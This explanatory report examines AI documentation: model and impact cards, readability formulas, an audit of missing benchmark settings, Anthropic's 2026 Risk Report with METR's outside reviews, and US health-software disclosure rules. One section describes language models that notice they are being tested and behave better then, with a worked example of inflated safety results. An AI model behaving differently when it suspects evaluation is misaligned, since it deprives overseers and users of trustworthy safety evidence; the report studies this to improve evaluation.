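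The researchers then recruited 235 people in the United States through Prolific. They were 65 developers who used AI every day, 65 compliance experts (who check that companies follow the law) and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. The study used two invented supermarket systems. One recognised customers' faces at the checkout so they could pay without a card, and the other read number plates in the car park.

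Each participant read the card for one system and a full report on the other. The report covered the same topics in more detail. After each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee. Members of the public wrote to the organisation that had installed the system, to thank it or ask it to remove the system.

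Two of the paper's authors scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. A vague email that could have been about any AI system scored 1. To score 5, an email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation, and use varied arguments about matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards.

| Average result | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
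|---|---|---|---|
| Email score with report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email score with card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Arguments per email with report | 2.61 | 2.95 | 1.57 |
| Arguments per email with card | 3.53 | 3.26 | 2.34 |
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability of report (0 to 100) | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of card (0 to 100) | 67 | 69 | 63 |
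| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

All three groups wrote higher-scoring emails in less time with the card than with the report. The time saved ranged from 17% for the public to 25% for compliance experts. Members of the public who used the card scored higher than professionals who used the report. The difference in scores between the two formats was highly significant, and self-rated expertise made no significant difference.

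Usability ratings rose most among the public, but they still gave the card only 63, slightly below the average of about 68 for products rated on this scale. A large minority preferred the report. Some participants found the card too thin for a serious decision. One developer called it "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing.

### Whether a better email is a better decision

Participants decided whether to support a system. Neither choice counted as correct, and the scores measured how well participants argued. Someone who recommended a harmful system with detailed arguments would score higher than someone who rejected it in one sentence.

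The scoring also suited the card, because the markers rewarded emails that covered benefits, risks, safeguards and data, which are the card's main headings. A participant could do well by working down the card and writing a sentence on each part. That is a useful way to organise an email, but it requires little judgement about which risk matters most.

Participants earned about $12 an hour regardless of what they wrote, so they had little reason to study a long report. Members of the public spent an average of six and a half minutes reading it and writing the email. The experiment therefore compares a card with a report that many people had probably skimmed. That is a fair comparison for a busy manager, but a regulator with a week to read the report might get much more from it.

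The card could also mislead. It mainly gives each model's accuracy, which can be high even when most of a model's warnings are wrong, as with the fraud classifier. A coloured bar shows the risk level. Under the AI Act, "high risk" is a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for, but readers might take it to mean that harm is likely.

Researchers could test decisions using a system with a known fault. Suppose the full report on the fraud classifier mentions on page 30 that a third of honest seasonal workers face an investigation. Researchers could count how many people find this fact and refuse the system or demand a change. Readers of the report might never reach page 30, and readers of a card would see the fact only if its writer had included it, so the result would depend heavily on who wrote the card. Bogucka and colleagues' example card for a system that allocates housing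 benefit would suit such a test, but they did not include it in their experiment. They do not regard cards as a replacement for full reports where a company has to prove that it complies with the law.

### Length, plain language and missing readers

Bogucka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed short and long versions of a model card to non-experts. People rated the long versions as harder to understand, but the short ones made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. These are ratings, so they do not show which version taught people more.

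The lower trust may have been reasonable, because a short card offers less evidence. But if buyers trust a model more when its card is longer, suppliers have a reason to pad their cards.

Designers often use a formula to check whether a text is plain enough. The most popular is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which corresponds to a year of US schooling:

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

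An early version of the Impact Assessment Card had a reading grade of 11, which suits readers aged 16 or 17. The readability formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. For example, it gives "The model refers each claim made on a Tuesday" a grade of about 4, suitable for a nine-year-old, because the sentence has nine words and 12 syllables.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula is a poor measure of readability. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 plain-language summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula reached only 0.37. In one summary that people found easy, the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" worsened the formulas' scores, although the text explained it as a very serious lung disease.

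Five language models did better, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. But in the study of Report Cards described earlier, a language model's clarity ratings had almost no correlation with people's. Developers would be safer asking a few intended readers to explain a card in their own words.

Some readers need different information as well as simpler words. According to Bogucka and colleagues, Kawakami and colleagues studied how well documents such as datasheets serve regulators and civil society organisations (including charities and campaign groups). The technical details did not match the decisions these readers had to make, and the documents did not make clear what the risks would mean in practice. The readers also had few chances to evaluate the documents themselves. A welfare charity, for example, may have little use for the number of parameters in a fraud model, but would want to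 know how many honest people could lose a payment and how they could appeal.

Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, propose a separate version of the model card that gives policymakers enough background to ask good follow-up questions. They argue that missing safety details can matter more to these readers than to the developers for whom most cards are written. Their example is LAION-400M, a public dataset. They found that model cards gave too little information about where its data came from.

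### One record, two versions

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines test results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Readers can switch between a plain summary and a research version, both generated from the same record. If a company instead wrote separate cards for experts and non-experts, the cards might become inconsistent over time.

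The record also includes details that a headline score leaves out. For the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a reader can trace the number to a particular set of questions (MATH-500), the section on advanced mathematics, and the measure used (accuracy). The website then checks whether the report includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the result can fairly be compared with others.

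If a developer has not published the "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, the research version lists that setting as missing. The plain version reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

That sentence is easy to read but can be wrong. For ordinary benchmarks, the check covers two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. If a developer published every prompt in full but left out the temperature, readers of the plain version would wrongly believe that the prompts were secret. "The developer has not published all the settings needed to repeat this test" would be accurate and just as easy to read.

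Reuel and colleagues used the system to audit public test results. Of the 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test.

| Detail | Share of results without it |
|---|---|
| Maximum length of an answer | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Plan and limits for the test (agents only) | 100% |

In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside organisation had reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside organisations had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. The more important finding for a manager is that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, so those results could not be compared with anyone else's. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same measure, scores differed by more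 than the audit's 5% threshold.

Much of the audit's data comes from leaderboards and shared databases, so a setting that appears only in a developer's technical report would count as missing. The figure of 96.5% is better read as evidence that people who look up a score in public databases seldom find the test conditions with it. It does not mean that 96.5% of the results are wrong or impossible to repeat.

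Reuel and colleagues based the design partly on interviews with 12 technical and policy specialists, who were generally positive about it, and one thought it saved a huge amount of time. But the interviews did not test whether people drew correct conclusions from the plain version, and the researchers have left systematic usability tests for later. A simple test would show people the sentence about prompts and ask what the developer had failed to publish.

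### True reports that leave things out

Most cards and reports come from the company that built the model. The company chooses what to test and which results to publish, and a reassuring report can bring in customers and satisfy regulators. Its motives can also conflict. A company about to sell shares may want investors to expect fast progress and regulators to believe it is under control. Readers therefore can't correct for bias just by assuming every claim is too optimistic.

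Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is an unusually well-documented example, because outsiders also read the private version. The report covers catastrophic risks from the company's models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic meets its safety policy's threshold for this risk when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation of research by AI is a plausible cause.

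Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

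The outside reader was METR, a California non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR found in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the report understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

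The public statement was true by that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily assume the figure was about 1.5, and would not learn that the company thought a figure above two was plausible. "Probably a little under two, and possibly more" would have included both facts in about the same space.

A report can also mislead by answering a narrower question than the one readers care about. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument in Anthropic's February report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers does not show how much faster they work with it.

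METR's separate study of the acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the assessment team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

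Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The public therefore has to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which METR considered far from ideal.

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of the British parliament, White (2026) writes that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. The company removed information that was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify and calls it a trade-off. Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected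 from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The summary of a Scripps News story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), omits more details of METR's finding. It states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR's finding was about well-specified tasks, used a 19-month comparison period, and included a range of uncertainty.

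The August report also contained information that reflected badly on Anthropic. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it had not omitted the worst. Readers can't check that assumption from the report, and the company's admission of some faults is only weak evidence that it hid no others.

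An outside review helps most when the reviewer controls both the evidence and the decision to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers state these terms at the start, so readers can take them into account. If a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it existed.

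### When a model suspects a test

An honest report can still mislead if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. The fraud classifier treats test claims and real ones the same way, but a language model may notice that a situation looks artificial and become more careful. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported this awareness in its models and warned that it reduces confidence in the test results.

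The effect on a report can be large:

Reported rate of bad behaviour = share of tests not suspected × rate in those tests + share of tests suspected × rate in those tests

Suppose two versions of a model each behave badly in 4% of real cases and in 4% of tests they don't suspect are tests, but never in tests they do suspect.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour in real use | 4% | 4% |
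| Tests the model suspects | 50% | 90% |
| Bad behaviour in the report | 2% | 0.4% |

The report would show a fivefold improvement even though the model was no safer. A manager who read only the last row could choose the new version thinking it was safer.

Publishing separate results for the tests a model suspected were tests and those it didn't would help, but the two groups are hard to tell apart. Evaluators can look for suspicion in the text a model writes while it works, but the model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Splitting the results also leaves fewer tests in each group. If the new version suspects 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves badly in four of the other 100, its true rate of bad behaviour in unsuspected tests could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Suspicion doesn't always change a model's behaviour, so a high rate of suspicion makes the results uncertain but doesn't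 prove them wrong. A summary that gives the rate of bad behaviour should therefore also give the rate of suspicion.

### The American rule for health software

Governments can require companies to disclose facts they might otherwise leave out, as the EU does for training data. The US federal office for health information technology issued a regulation of this kind, called HTI-1, for software that manages patients' records. Since January 2025, certified software has had to give users access to 31 facts about any predictive tool its developer supplies with it, such as a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

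The facts include the tool's purpose, the uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the developer tried to make it fair, how well it performs, and how often the developer checks it. A hospital can use them to find out whether anyone tested a sepsis tool outside the place that built it. The duty does not cover every tool that a hospital buys elsewhere and adds to its system.

In December 2025, the same office proposed another regulation, HTI-5, which would drop these "model card" requirements as part of a wider reduction in its rules for certified software. The public could comment until 27 February 2026. Companies' duties do not change until a final rule takes effect, so hospitals need to check the current regulation before they rely on the disclosures.

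The rule guarantees clinicians access to the disclosures, but they may not use them. Software logs could show how often clinicians open them. A low count on the wards would not prove that the disclosures were useless, because the committee that chooses a hospital's software might read every line even if doctors with a few minutes for each patient never look at them. To learn whether the disclosures help, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without them.

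Research on similar labels for patients has focused on how people feel about them. In an experiment on labels for medical AI devices, Zhu et al. (2026) found that information about regulatory approval, performance, supervision by a health professional and added value increased trust and the intention to use a device, raising the odds by a factor of 1.47 to 1.73. For a patient starting at 50%, that would raise the chance to about 60%. Patients also said they understood the labels well.

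A label that raises trust in a good device could also raise trust in a bad one, so these results do not show that patients would make better choices. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues argue in *npj Digital Medicine* that cards and labels for health AI need to be backed by regulation, link to more detailed information, and be tested with users.
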